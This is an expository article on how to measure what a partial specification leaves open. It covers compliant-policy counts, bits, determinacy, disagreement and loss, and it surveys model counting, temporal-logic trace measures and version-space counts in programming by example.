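# Measuring how much behaviour a partial specification determines

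## What is a partial specification, and what does it leave open?

A specification describes what a system should do. It can be a set of worked examples, a logical formula, a score to maximise, a body of training data or a written rulebook. Almost every specification is partial, meaning that systems that behave differently can all satisfy it. Programmers rely on this freedom to choose faster or simpler methods, but it also allows a system to satisfy its specification in full and still do something the author never wanted. Researchers in program synthesis (the automatic writing of programs), formal verification (the proof that programs meet stated conditions) and machine learning have each developed ways to measure how much behaviour a specification determines and how much harm could result from what it leaves open.

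The measurements treat every possible implementation as a point in a space and a specification as a region of that space. MIT's *Designing Specifications* (2015), a reading for a programming course, describes this picture and gives the example of a routine that looks for a value in a list and returns its position. One version searches from the front and another from the back. If the specification requires only some position where the value occurs, it allows both versions, although they return different positions when the value occurs more than once. If the specification instead requires the lowest such position, the region shrinks and excludes the version that searches from the back. The two versions also differ when the value is missing (one returns the length of the list, the other −1), but neither violates the specification, because it covers only lists that contain the value.

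A *policy* is a rule for what a system does in every situation it could face; a program is one kind of policy. The *target behaviour* is what the specification's author wants the system to do, including in situations the specification leaves out. The policies that satisfy a specification form its *compliant set*, and a specification is *partial* when that set contains policies that behave differently from one another.

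Writers on formal methods often define a specification as a set of runs rather than a set of policies. Surfing Complexity's *Formal specs as sets of behaviors*, a blog post on software modelling, treats a specification as a set of behaviours, where a behaviour is the record of a single run's inputs and outputs. The two definitions agree if a policy counts as compliant when every run it can produce belongs to the set.

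### Eight situations, 256 policies

Suppose an automated records desk answers yes or no to requests for documents. Requests differ in whether the requester is on the staff, whether the document is confidential or ordinary, and whether a manager has approved the release, so there are eight possible situations. The author writes two rules. Under the first, staff get every ordinary document, and they get a confidential one if and only if a manager has approved its release. Under the second, anyone gets an ordinary document if a manager has approved its release.

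| Situation | Requester | Document | Approval | Answer under the rules | Answer the author wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | staff | ordinary | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | staff | ordinary | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | staff | confidential | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | staff | confidential | no | no | no |
| 5 | outsider | ordinary | yes | yes | yes |
| 6 | outsider | ordinary | no | open | either |
| 7 | outsider | confidential | no | open | no |
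| 8 | outsider | confidential | yes | open | not yet decided |

A policy for the desk is a column of eight answers, so there are 2⁸ = 256 policies. The rules fix five answers and leave three free, so the compliant set contains 2³ = 8 policies. *Measuring What a Specification Determines* (Grynets, Kostetskyi and Lyashkevych, 2026) calls a decision determined when all conforming implementations resolve it the same way. By this definition, the answers are determined in situations 1 to 5 but not in situations 6 to 8.

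The rules eliminate 248 of the 256 policies, about 97 per cent. Four of the eight that remain give an outsider a confidential document without any approval, and exactly half of the original 256 did the same. The size of a compliant set and the danger in it therefore need separate measures.

### Five forms of specification

The desk's author could have conveyed the same five answers in other ways, such as by giving examples. The compliant set would then contain every program that reproduces the given input-output pairs, whatever it does on other inputs. Five worked examples would leave the same eight policies in that set as the two rules do.

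A formal condition usually has a precondition, which limits the inputs it covers, and a postcondition, which relates output to input. Under the definition in *SpecRL* (2026), a paper on training models to write such conditions, the specification admits an input-output pair whenever the precondition is false or the postcondition is true. In the paper's example, a routine should return the largest number in an array. The postcondition accepts any sufficiently large number, and the precondition requires a non-empty array, so any output complies when the array is empty. Both flaws enlarge the compliant set, although the second looks like strictness. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) extends the formal approach from program outputs to the world with a "safety specification", a mathematical description of which effects of an AI system are acceptable.

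A reward function assigns a number to each step a system takes. As a specification, it allows the policies that earn the highest possible total. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) treats a task as a "set of acceptable policies" and studies which of these sets a reward function can pick out. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that each state always has a non-empty list of allowed actions, and that the optimal policies are all those that choose from these lists, in any combination. The records desk has this structure, with one allowed answer in each of situations 1 to 5 and two in each of the others.

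Training data, an error measure and a tolerance together allow any model that scores well enough. These models can differ on inputs the data do not cover, which machine-learning researchers call underspecification. Written rules allow any system whose decisions obey them. Grynets and colleagues work with a large set of such rules, 18 documents on moving a database from Oracle's software to PostgreSQL, another database system. The line between systems that comply and systems that don't is less definite for prose than for a formula, because someone has to interpret a prose rule before anyone can test compliance with it.

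### Why an answer is open

The table's three open rows are open for different reasons. In situation 6, the author is indifferent because the desk's ordinary documents are also on a public website. Refusing to release one delays an outsider by a minute, and releasing it discloses nothing new.

Large standards leave a great deal open by design. The standard for the C programming language lists 63 cases of "unspecified" behaviour, where a compiler may do any of several things (Red Hat, 2022). One short program compares two empty strings and may correctly return either 0 or 1, depending on whether the compiler stores them as one object or two, but it must not crash. In another 127 cases, the makers of each compiler choose the behaviour but must document their choice. The committee that began the standard in the early 1980s allowed this variation because compilers already disagreed, and it wanted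 to disrupt them and existing C code as little as possible.

The C standard also lists more than 200 cases of undefined behaviour, on which it places no requirements. Leaving these cases open on purpose can do damage, because a compiler may optimise on the assumption that such code never runs and delete a check that controls access. Behaviour that the standard doesn't specify is also undefined, even if it isn't on the list, so a case the committee forgot has the same status as one it left open deliberately. Whether a gap is harmful is a separate question from whether it was intended. An accidental gap can be harmless too, since whoever wrote the search routine may never have thought about repeated values and would accept either position if asked.

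Situation 7 results from an important oversight. The author had staff in mind when writing about confidential documents and did not think of outsiders. *Semantic Guidance and Feedback for the Construction of Specifications and Implementations* (Attie, Zaraket and colleagues, 2013) offers a way to describe this fault. It sorts behaviours into good, bad and "don't care", with the last covering inputs outside the precondition. A specification that admits a bad behaviour is under-constrained. An accurate one admits all the good behaviours and none of the bad, however many don't-care behaviours it admits, so a single intention can have many accurate specifications.

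A worked example from Attie and colleagues shows how a harmless gap in a specification can become harmful when the intended use changes. They had specified a search that returns any position of a value within a given range. They then considered using the routine as a priority queue, where position matters and they needed the rightmost match. In the list 5, 2, 7, 6, 7, 8, the number 7 is at positions 2 and 4, counting from zero. The program returned 2, which the specification allowed. They had to add a clause that no later position in the range holds the value, and rewrite the program to search from the right.

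Their method finds such gaps by showing individual cases to the specification's author, who labels each good or bad. The label then indicates whether to strengthen or weaken the conditions. The method assumes that people judge cases more reliably than they write specifications, which is plausible, but somebody still has to think of the revealing case. This is true even when the conditions are general. Surfing Complexity points out that a counter that reads 5, goes up by one and then reads 3 obeys the rule that a counter never shows a negative number. Greaves observes in *Is a formal specification complete?*, a Cambridge lecture slide, that a designer can keep adding such conditions with no obvious point at which to stop.

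In situation 8, the author has not decided whether a manager's approval should suffice for an outsider. Grynets and colleagues handle such cases with a convention they call ambiguity-stop, which requires the specification either to determine a decision or to record it as an open question. Doing neither counts as a defect. Their migration documents contain 81 identifiers for open questions, and the format requires an owner and a due date for each. Whoever implements the specification should stop and flag an open question instead of guessing.

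The convention distinguishes indecision from oversight only for questions that somebody has thought to ask. The authors checked their documents by scanning for dangling references and unflagged unfinished passages, but such a scan cannot find a decision that nobody noticed was needed. In a pilot, Grynets and colleagues had three language models and a conventional migration tool convert the same database schemas, which revealed twelve gaps. Three led to code that PostgreSQL rejected, and reviewers reading the documents had missed all three.

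### When the specification excludes the target

A specification can also be too narrow. Suppose a typing error changes the answer in situation 3 from yes to no. Eight policies still comply and five answers are still fixed, but every compliant policy now refuses staff a document that a manager has approved for them. Counting the compliant policies cannot reveal the error. In the extreme case, the compliant set is empty. MIT's example is a routine required to open a named file, which no program can guarantee because it may lack permission.

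Attie and colleagues call such a specification over-constrained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports many cases in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks in which a model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, which is then checked by tests the model has not seen. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent. In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests rejected correct solutions because they required particular implementation details. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working repair that used another name failed. In a further 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for functionality that the description had not requested. These rates cannot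 be applied to all 500 tasks, because OpenAI picked ones that a strong model had trouble with, but they do show that a test can fail because of a fault in the specification.

Sometimes a specification must either allow a bad policy or exclude a good one, because its form cannot express the exact set of acceptable policies. Abel and colleagues give an example with two states and two possible actions in each, which makes four policies. All are acceptable except the one that takes the second action in both states. Each action in each state belongs to some acceptable policy, so a reward that makes all three acceptable policies optimal must make both actions optimal in both states. The unacceptable policy is then optimal as well.

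The same problem would arise at the records desk if the author wanted the same answer in situations 7 and 8 but did not mind which answer it was, since a reward of this kind cannot make the right answer in one situation depend on the answer given in another. One way around this is to require only that the acceptable policies score better than the bad one, without all scoring equally well. Abel and colleagues show that their own example then has a solution. Another is to use rewards with several components. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that these can capture any set of deterministic policies.

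### Why full compliance can still go wrong

According to Analytics India Magazine, researchers at DeepMind distinguish an ideal specification (what the designer wants), a design specification (the blueprint) and a revealed specification (the behaviour that results). Testing and verification compare behaviour with the blueprint, so they can succeed completely even when the blueprint differs from what the designer wants. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, checks that a program does only what its specification allows. *SpecRL* notes that Dafny does not check whether the specification also allows things the program should never do, so a condition that is always true passes every time.

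Nothing in a specification distinguishes the target from the other members of the compliant set. Whoever builds the system makes the remaining choices, based on convenience, cost or habit. The result is usually a program that gives the same answer every time, so running it repeatedly reveals nothing about the alternatives. A records desk that answers yes in situation 7 will do so consistently, and will pass every check that can be derived from the two rules.

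Mathematics is an unusually clean case because proof settles whether an answer meets the specification. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran an AI research agent on 700 of Paul Erdős's problems that a public database listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Human graders could mark 200 of the candidate solutions right or wrong. Of these, 137 were flawed and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 addressed the problem Erdős had intended. The other 50 solved a different problem that the wording allowed.

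Most of the mismatches came from terms with more than one accepted meaning, because the researchers had not given the agent the database's conventions. Others came from errors in transcription or in Erdős's own writings. The database had copied the published statement of problem 75 accurately, and the agent found a nontrivial solution, but outside experts then pointed out that Erdős had misstated the problem in the original paper. The unintended readings were often much easier than the intended ones, so a solver that accepts any valid reading tends to end up with them.

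Stronger provers do not fix this, since they prove whatever statement they receive. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of 68 conjectures written in the proof-checking language Lean, adds a check where the error enters, when the statement is written. For 17 problems that had no existing Lean statement, an automated pipeline wrote one, and Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who maintains the database of Erdős problems, reviewed each statement for faithfulness to the original problem. Software can decide whether a proof establishes the statement, but Bloom had to judge whether the statement captures the problem by reading it.

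## In what units can the gap be measured?

The gap a specification leaves can be stated as a number of policies, a number of bits, a share of decisions, a probability or an amount of harm. These figures can change independently. The records desk is small enough that we can calculate all five by hand.

### Six measures of the records desk

The simplest measure is the number of compliant policies, which is 8. Each additional open yes-or-no question doubles this number, so it is often easier to use its base-2 logarithm, the number of *bits* still open. Since log₂ 8 = 3, the author would have to settle three more yes-or-no questions to fix the desk's behaviour completely. The original 256 policies amount to 8 bits, so the rules settled 5 bits.

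The logarithm of the count is the right number of bits only if all the compliant policies are equally likely. Otherwise there are several definitions to choose from. Yasuoka and Terauchi (2010), in *Quantitative Information Flow*, compare the definitions security researchers use to measure how much information a program leaks about a secret. In one example, a login program that checks a single guess against four equally likely passwords leaks 0.81 bits by Shannon entropy, which measures average uncertainty, and 1 bit by min-entropy, which depends on the chance of guessing the secret on the first try. The measures also differ at the desk if one compliant policy has a probability of one half and the other seven share the rest equally. The logarithm of the count is still 3 bits, but the Shannon entropy is 2.4 bits and the min-entropy is 1 bit.

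A *prior* gives every policy a weight before the specification is taken into account, and the weights add up to 1. The prior weight of the compliant set is the total weight of its members. If all 256 policies weigh the same, this is 8/256, or about 3 per cent. If the desk's builder tends to release things, each answer might instead be yes with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The rules require four yeses and one no, so the prior weight is then 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or about 8 per cent. The same eight policies comply in both cases, but the rules exclude less of the prior weight in the second.

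*Determinacy* is the share of decisions that the specification settles. Grynets and colleagues write M(δ) for the way an implementation M resolves a decision δ, so a specification S determines δ if M(δ) = M′(δ) for every conforming pair M and M′. If Δ is the set of relevant decisions and Det(S) the set of those that S determines, then

det(S) = |Det(S)| / |Δ|

which is 5/8 for the desk.

The formula's result depends on how finely the author divides up the decisions. If the table had separate rows for staff requests made by day and by night, it would have twelve rows, nine of them determined, and determinacy would rise to 75 per cent even though the rules were the same. The formula also gives a perfect score to a specification that nothing can satisfy, because there are no conforming implementations that could differ. In practice researchers have to estimate determinacy from a few implementations,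 which may agree because the people who wrote them share habits, as Grynets and colleagues found when they tested the estimate.

*Expected disagreement* is the probability that two compliant policies, drawn independently, answer a random request differently, so it takes into account how often each situation arises. If the eight situations are equally common, the request falls in an open one with probability 3/8, and the policies then differ half the time, which gives 3/16, or about 19 per cent. The largest disagreement between any two compliant policies, called the *diameter* of the set, is 3/8.

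Tosh and Dasgupta (2017), in *Diameter-Based Active Learning*, use both quantities to study systems that choose which examples a person should label. They argue against judging progress by the prior weight of the remaining candidates, because a system's eventual error depends on how much the candidates differ. They also prove that expected disagreement limits error. If the target has probability p among the candidates, the first of the two random draws is the target with probability p, and the disagreement is then the second draw's error. The average error is therefore at most the expected disagreement divided by p.

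This guarantee is weak when p is small. If the desk's author wanted one particular policy out of the eight, p would be 1/8 and the bound would be 1.5, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The true average error would be 3/16. The guarantee also requires the target to be among the candidates, so it fails for a specification that excludes the target by mistake.

One third of the desk's expected disagreement comes from situation 6, where the author doesn't mind which answer an outsider gets. *Worst-case loss* leaves out such differences because it measures the greatest harm, judged by the target, that a compliant choice could cause. If giving an outsider a confidential document without approval causes a loss of 100 units, and neither answer in situation 6 causes any loss, the worst-case loss for a single decision is 100. This calculation excludes situation 8, whose loss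 is undefined until the author decides what should happen there.

Loss can also be measured by how far a design falls short of its target. *A Generic Approach to Quantitative Verification* (Fahrenberg, 2022) describes three designs for a railway crossing where the gates must close 60 seconds before the train arrives. The designs guarantee 60 seconds, 58 seconds and 1 second. An ordinary verifier fails the last two without distinguishing between them, whereas Fahrenberg assigns the three designs distances of 0, 2 and 59. If the specification had required only that the gates close before the train arrives, all three designs would comply, and the worst would fall 59 seconds short of the 60-second target.

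### Where the measures come apart

Suppose the desk's three open situations become rare, each making up one request in a thousand. Suppose also that the confidential files start to include the addresses of protected witnesses, which raises the loss from a wrong release in situation 7 from 100 units to a million.

| Measure | Original desk | Open situations rare | Situation 7 also catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
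| Compliant policies | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Bits still open | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Determinacy | 5/8 | 5/8 | 5/8 |
| Prior weight, all policies equal | 1/32 | 1/32 | 1/32 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.1875 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| Worst-case loss in one decision | 100 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Average loss per request under the worst compliant policy | 12.5 | 0.1 | 1,000 |

The first four measures depend only on the rules and the prior, so neither change affects them. Expected disagreement falls by a factor of 125 when the open situations become rare, but the witnesses' addresses don't affect it. Worst-case loss depends on the addresses but not on how rare the situations are. The last row combines frequency with harm, so it is the most useful figure if losses add up and the least useful if a single release would be intolerable. It also requires knowing how often each situation will arise, which is usually a guess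 for rare situations.

Determinacy and expected disagreement can differ even more when the open decisions are linked. *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024) describes a case where the candidates are the target and n other rules, each of which is wrong on a single input that turns up with probability 1/n. If n is 1,000 and each rule is wrong on a different input, every input has some pair of candidates that disagrees on it, so determinacy is zero. Reporting that the specification determined nothing would be correct but misleading, because no two candidates differ on more than two inputs in a thousand, and picking one out takes only about 10 bits.

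Two specifications can also have nearly the same determinacy and very different counts. Shaw, Juba and Meel (2023), in *An Approximate Skolem Function Counter*, consider a program that must split a number up to 31 into two factors, neither of them 1. The task is possible for 19 numbers, of which 12 have one answer, five (12, 16, 18, 20 and 28) have two, and two (24 and 30) have three. Determinacy is therefore 12/19, or 63 per cent, almost the same as the desk's, but the specification can be met in 2⁵ × 3² = 288 ways, or 8.2 bits. Unlike determinacy, the count depends on how many options each open decision has.

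### Programs or behaviours

All these counts treat two programs as one if they behave identically. Shaw and colleagues explicitly count a circuit that returns its input and a circuit that negates its input twice as the same function. Counting program texts would give a different answer, because anyone can pad a program with steps that cancel out, so every behaviour that a program can produce has infinitely many texts.

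Limiting the length of texts makes their number finite, but the two counts can still differ. One policy that satisfies the desk's rules is to release a document if it is ordinary or a manager has approved it, whoever is asking. A short program can implement this policy, which gives the five required answers and then yes, no and yes in situations 6, 7 and 8. Another compliant policy gives no, yes and no in those three situations. Its program is longer because it has to treat outsiders separately, releasing to them only approved ordinary documents and unapproved confidential ones. Under any modest limit on length, the first policy will tend to have more texts, because its shorter program leaves more room for padded variants.

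Choosing a text at random therefore means using a prior that favours behaviours with short programs. This may be a sensible prior, but it depends on the programming language, because a language with a built-in command for the second policy would give that policy a short program. Anyone claiming that "most compliant programs" do something needs to specify whether they are counting texts or behaviours, and in which language.

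### Infinite spaces need a weighting

The desk has a finite number of policies because it faces only eight situations. A system that runs indefinitely, or accepts inputs of any length, usually has infinitely many. No prior can give every policy on an infinite list the same weight, because the weights must sum to one and equal weights would sum to either zero or infinity. Counting the compliant policies is therefore not useful for such a system until someone sets a size limit or chooses unequal weights.

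Researchers have studied this problem closely for temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "always", "eventually" and "in the next step". Torfah and Zimmermann (2014), in *The Complexity of Counting Models of Linear-time Temporal Logic*, point out that a temporal formula is satisfied either by no system or by infinitely many. They therefore count only systems and *traces* (step-by-step records of a single run) up to a chosen size. They propose the number of implementations as a measure of how much room a specification leaves, and of how much a new requirement would reduce it. Their trace count includes some duplicates because it describes an endless trace as an opening followed by a loop. At length two, for example, it counts the endless repetition of *a* twice, as *a* followed by a loop of *a* and as a loop of *aa*.

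Another approach measures how fast the number of permitted traces grows with their length. Cavezza, Alrajeh and György (2018), in *A Weakness Measure for GR(1) Formulae*, compare two conditions on three yes-or-no signals, *a*, *b* and *c*. One requires *a* and *b* to be true at every step, which leaves 2 of the 8 possible combinations each time. The other requires only *c* to be true at every step, which leaves 4. Neither condition implies the other, so implication does not rank them. But after ten steps, the stricter one allows 1,024 traces and the looser one more than a million. Their growth rates, called entropy, are 1/3 and 2/3 on a scale where 1 means no restriction.

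In *The Density of Linear-time Properties*, Finkbeiner and Torfah (2018) measure the share of all traces of a given length that satisfy a condition, and how that share changes as the length increases. For "*a* holds until *b* does", the share approaches 2/3. At each step, *b* is true in half of the possible combinations of values, which satisfies the condition. Both signals are false in a quarter, which violates it. In the remaining quarter only *a* is true, and the outcome depends on later steps. The condition is therefore twice as likely to be satisfied as violated. Finkbeiner and Torfah prove that the share always converges for conditions that a finite automaton can recognise, including everything temporal logic can express. For some other conditions, it oscillates for ever.

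These methods can give opposite results. The share of traces tends to zero for both conditions that Cavezza and colleagues compare, so it cannot separate them, although their growth rates differ by a factor of two. For the condition "from some point on, *a* is always true", the growth rate, or entropy, is 1. This is the maximum, as if the condition excluded nothing, because any finite opening can still lead to a trace that satisfies it. Cavezza and colleagues prefer Hausdorff dimension, which for this condition considers only the freedom left once *a* stays true. There is none, so the value is 0. Entropy is the better choice for someone who cares about the first hour of operation, and dimension is better for the long run.

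If every policy that satisfies one specification also satisfies another, the first is at least as tight as the second, whatever prior is used to weight the policies. But for most pairs of specifications, the two sets of satisfying policies overlap without either containing the other, and ranking those pairs requires choosing weights.

### Exact counting is hard

Counting can be impractical even in a finite space. A policy for the desk assigns yes or no to eight variables, and the two rules are a formula that the assignment must satisfy. Counting is trivial for the desk because its formula fixes variables one at a time. In general, though, a formula links its variables, and there is no obvious shortcut to checking every assignment.

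Finding one satisfying assignment is a classic hard problem in computer science (satisfiability, or SAT), and counting them all is harder still. *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (2026) describes counting as "highly intractable" and #P-complete, meaning that it is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Comparing two quantities can be as hard as computing them. Yasuoka and Terauchi prove that it is #P-hard to decide which of two programs leaks more information, even when the programs have no loops and their variables can only be true or false.

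Approximation is much more feasible, because modern SAT solvers are good at finding a few solutions to large formulas. *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, 2013) introduced ApproxMC, a program that uses a solver to estimate the number of solutions. The user chooses a tolerance and a level of confidence. With a tolerance factor of 2 and 95 per cent confidence, the estimate has at least a 95 per cent chance of lying between half and twice the true count.

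1. Ask the solver for solutions until there are none left or the number passes a threshold, which is about 40 for a factor of 2. If the solutions run out first, the count is exact.
2. Otherwise, pick a random subset of the variables and toss a coin to decide whether an even or an odd number of them must be true. This parity constraint removes about half of the solutions.
3. If too many solutions remain, start again with a fresh random set of constraints, one more than before. With m constraints, the solutions fall into 2^m groups of roughly equal size, and the solver examines one of them.
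4. Once the chosen group is small enough to list and is not empty, multiply its size by 2^m.
5. Repeat the whole procedure (around 200 times for 95 per cent confidence) and take the median of the estimates.

In the records desk example, suppose one constraint requires an even number of yeses in situations 6 and 7, and another requires an odd number in situations 7 and 8. Two of the eight compliant policies survive, so the estimate is 2 × 2² = 8, which is correct. But a constraint that involves only situations 1 and 2, where every compliant policy answers yes, removes either all of the policies or none, and the estimate can then be wrong. Repeating the runs and taking the median protects the final estimate from such unlucky draws.

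The guarantee rests on a property that *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (2024) describes: for any two different assignments, each satisfies a random parity constraint with probability one half, independently of the other. This is enough to keep most groups close to the average size, and the constraints are simple to state and add to a formula. The 2026 paper on Pareto frontiers gives a rougher test that doesn't list the assignments in any group. It adds l constraints and checks only whether any assignment still satisfies the formula. If the true count is at least 16 times 2^l, the answer is yes with probability at least 93 per cent, and if the count is at most a sixteenth of 2^l, the answer is no with the same probability.

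In 2013 tests, Chakraborty and colleagues' approximate model counter handled formulas with tens of thousands of variables, and *Systematic Parameter Decision in Approximate Model Counting* (2025) follows its development to a seventh version. An error of a factor of 2 in the count is an error of only one bit.

The remaining obstacle is that a policy needs a variable for every situation. If requests differed in twenty yes-or-no features instead of three, the desk would face 1,048,576 situations. Shaw and colleagues avoid listing policies by multiplying the numbers of outputs allowed at each input, which gives the number of compliant functions when a specification restricts each input separately. For the three-feature desk, the product is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 × 2. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of the bits open at each input, so a sample of inputs is enough to estimate the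 total.

The program SkolemFC first builds a formula whose solutions are the inputs with at least two allowed outputs. It draws some of these open inputs at random, estimates the number of allowed outputs for each, averages the logarithms and multiplies the average by the estimated number of open inputs. In the factoring example, a sample might consist of 30, which has three allowed outputs, and 16, which has two. The average logarithm is 1.29 bits, and multiplying it by seven open inputs gives 9.0 bits, against a true value of 8.2. Dividing the estimated number of open inputs by the total number of inputs also gives an estimate of the share of inputs that the specification leaves undetermined.

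SkolemFC solved 375 of 609 test problems within ten hours each, whereas a program that visited every open input solved eight. On some problems, that program would have needed up to 10²³⁰ separate counts. SkolemFC's formal guarantee was loose: with a probability of at least 60 per cent, the estimated logarithm was within 80 per cent of the true one, so a specification with 100 open bits might be estimated at anywhere from 20 to 180. On 158 small problems with known answers, the largest error was only 3.5 per cent, but nobody can run that check on the large ones. Shaw and colleagues suggest using the result as a rough warning that a specification is vague, for which an order of magnitude is enough. The product rule also fails when a specification links its answers, for example by requiring the same answer in situations 7 and 8.

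### Comparing specifications by the traces they allow

Counting traces gives different figures from counting policies. A single request at the desk has 16 possible combinations of situation and answer, and the rules allow 11 of them. The rules exclude 31 per cent of one-request traces but 97 per cent of policies, because a policy must get all five determined answers right.

Trace counts can measure how much a specification has changed. *Automated Repair of Unrealisable LTL Specifications Guided by Model Counting* (Brizzio, Cordy and colleagues, 2021) addresses specifications that no system can satisfy in every environment. In one example, a controller must eventually grant every request for a shared resource but must grant nothing while the resource is unavailable. If the resource is never available, the controller cannot do both. The paper's program, AuRUS, generates altered versions of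 a specification and looks for one that a system can satisfy and that stays close to the original. To measure closeness, it counts the traces up to a given length that both the original and the altered version allow, divides this number by the number that each allows, and averages the two fractions. The result is 1 if the two versions allow the same traces and 0 if they have none in common.

Exact counting was too slow for this purpose. An earlier tool that counted traces as strings of text failed on 22 of the 26 specifications. AuRUS instead turns each formula into a small machine with a fixed number of states, records the number of moves between each pair of states in a matrix, and raises the matrix to a power to count the possible openings of a trace. For the condition "whenever *p* is true, *q* is true in the next step", the number of openings triples with each step: 4, 12, 36, 108. The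 true number of looping traces at length four is 351, because one opening can lead into several loops. Brizzio and colleagues accept the difference because the search only compares specifications to find which allows more, and they report that the estimate almost always ranks them correctly. Using this estimate, AuRUS found repairs for all 26 specifications.

*ACoRe* (2023), a method for resolving conflicts between a system's goals, uses the same approximate count to compare each proposed resolution with the original specification. *A Metric for Linear Temporal Logic* (2018) defines a distance between specifications from their sets of traces alone. Counting implementations would better reflect the choices a developer has, but it takes far more computation. Torfah and Zimmermann prove that counting traces up to a given length is #P-complete, while the corresponding problem for implementations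 belongs to a class defined by exponential running time.

The formula that Brizzio and colleagues use also works on policies. In situation 3 of the desk example, the old and new versions have no compliant policy in common, so their similarity is 0. The formula therefore detects the typing error, which a count of compliant policies does not. If the author adds a rule that outsiders never get a confidential document without approval, four of the eight policies remain, and the similarity is the average of 4/8 and 4/4, or 0.75. A rule that outsiders never get an ordinary document without approval also scores 0.75, although it settles a question the author did not care about and leaves the dangerous question open.

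## How many programs fit a set of examples, and how many examples are enough?

In programming by example, the user supplies some inputs with the outputs they should produce instead of writing code, and a synthesiser (software that writes programs) searches for a program that reproduces them. FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel since 2013, does this for columns of text. *Interactive Program Synthesis* (Le, Raza and colleagues, 2017) describes a user who wants 323-708-7700 to become (323) 708-7700, and 555.988.0139 to become (555) 988.0139. Neither example shows what should happen to a number without an area code.

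A synthesiser works within a fixed language, usually a small one built for the task. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) defines the *version space* as the subset of hypotheses consistent with all the examples. Here the hypotheses are programs in the synthesiser's language, so the version space is the part of the examples' compliant set that the language can express. The synthesiser uses a ranking rule to choose one of these programs, and the user may never learn that there were others. Le and colleagues cite a warning from John Walkenbach, an author of Excel textbooks, that many users would look at a few filled cells and assume the feature had worked.

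### Counting programs without listing them

Version spaces are far too large to list. A practical language for transforming data may contain 10²⁰ programs that fit a single example, according to *Information-theoretic User Interaction* (Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues, 2020). Le and colleagues mention sets of up to 10⁵⁰. *Version Space Algebra and its Application to Programming by Demonstration* (Lau, Domingos and Weld) proposed handling such sets by building large version spaces out of small ones.

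A *version-space algebra* has three kinds of part. A leaf lists a few programs or fragments. A union holds alternatives. A join takes an operation, such as putting one piece of text after another, and pairs every choice for the first piece with every choice for the second. Software counts the programs by counting the entries in each leaf, adding across each union and multiplying across each join.

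Suppose a program must extract four words from a line and put commas between them. If the language has 30 ways to describe where a word starts and 30 to describe where it ends, there are 900 ways to extract each word. The program can also output the word as a constant, which makes 901 options. If each comma can be produced in only one way, there are 901⁴ programs, or about 660 billion. The structure that represents them needs only 4 × 61 = 244 entries for the words (30 starts, 30 ends and one constant for each).

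Parts of the structure can also be shared. In *Version Space Algebras are Acyclic Tree Automata*, Koppel (2021) gives the example of expressions f(g(X), g(Y)), where X and Y can each be a, b or c. There are nine such expressions, but both positions can point to the same list of three letters.

When the user adds an example, the synthesiser can search only the programs consistent with the earlier examples instead of starting again. Le and colleagues prove that both methods produce the same version space, as long as the underlying search is exhaustive.

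### From 10⁴² programs to 18

*SYNGUAR* (Wang, Baluta and colleagues, 2021) uses these counts to work out how many examples a synthesiser needs. In its main illustration, the target program finds the first four words in a string and replaces the characters between them with commas. In the first example, "0E-E 2 u7kuZ85" becomes "0E,E,2,u7kuZ85". The table gives the number of programs that still fit after each example, and the equivalent number of bits.

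| Examples seen | Programs that fit | Bits still open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10⁴² | 140 |
| 2 | about 10²⁰ | 66 |
| 3 | about 10¹² | 40 |
| 4 and 5 | 304,128 | 18.2 |
| 6 | 864 | 9.8 |
| 7 | 216 | 7.8 |
| 8 to 10 | 144 | 7.2 |
| 11 | 36 | 5.2 |
| 12 | 18 | 4.2 |

The second example alone removed about 73 bits, because a string of text has so many possible values that few wrong programs produce the right one by luck. A yes-or-no answer from the records desk can remove at most one bit. Later examples removed fewer bits, and the fifth, ninth and tenth removed none, because every remaining program already agreed on them.

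The synthesiser could still return a wrong program even as the count fell. After two examples, it returned one that took the first two characters of the string as the first word, because the first separator happened to come after two characters in both examples. It was still returning a wrong program after nine examples, when 144 programs remained.

### How many random examples are enough?

SynGuar, a method by Wang and colleagues, relies on a bound that Blumer and colleagues published in 1987. A program is *bad* if it gives the wrong output on more than a fraction ε of inputs, and |H| is the number of programs that remain.

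1. A bad program matches one new random example with a probability below 1 − ε.
2. It matches m independent examples with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
3. At most |H| of the remaining programs are bad, so the probability that any bad one matches all m examples is below |H|e^(−εm).
4. To keep this probability below δ, it is enough that

m > (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

For 18 programs, an error tolerance of 5 per cent and a failure probability of 2 per cent, this is 20 × (ln 18 + ln 50) = 20 × (2.89 + 3.91) = 136.05, so 137 further examples are enough. With at least 98 per cent confidence, any of the 18 programs that fits them all has an error rate of at most 5 per cent. At these settings, each bit still open adds about 14 examples.

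The 137 examples have to be new. SynGuar has already discarded every program that failed any of the first twelve examples, so testing the remaining 18 programs on those twelve again cannot identify a bad one. The new examples also have to be random, because step 1 treats a program's error rate as its chance of failing the next example. If a user picks easy cases, a bad program can pass all of them.

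The counts are upper bounds because they count program texts, and several texts can behave identically. Adding across a union can also count a program twice if it appears under two alternatives. Both errors are safe, since a count that is too high only makes SynGuar require more examples than necessary. If the true number in the illustration were 9 instead of 18, SynGuar would require about 14 more examples than necessary.

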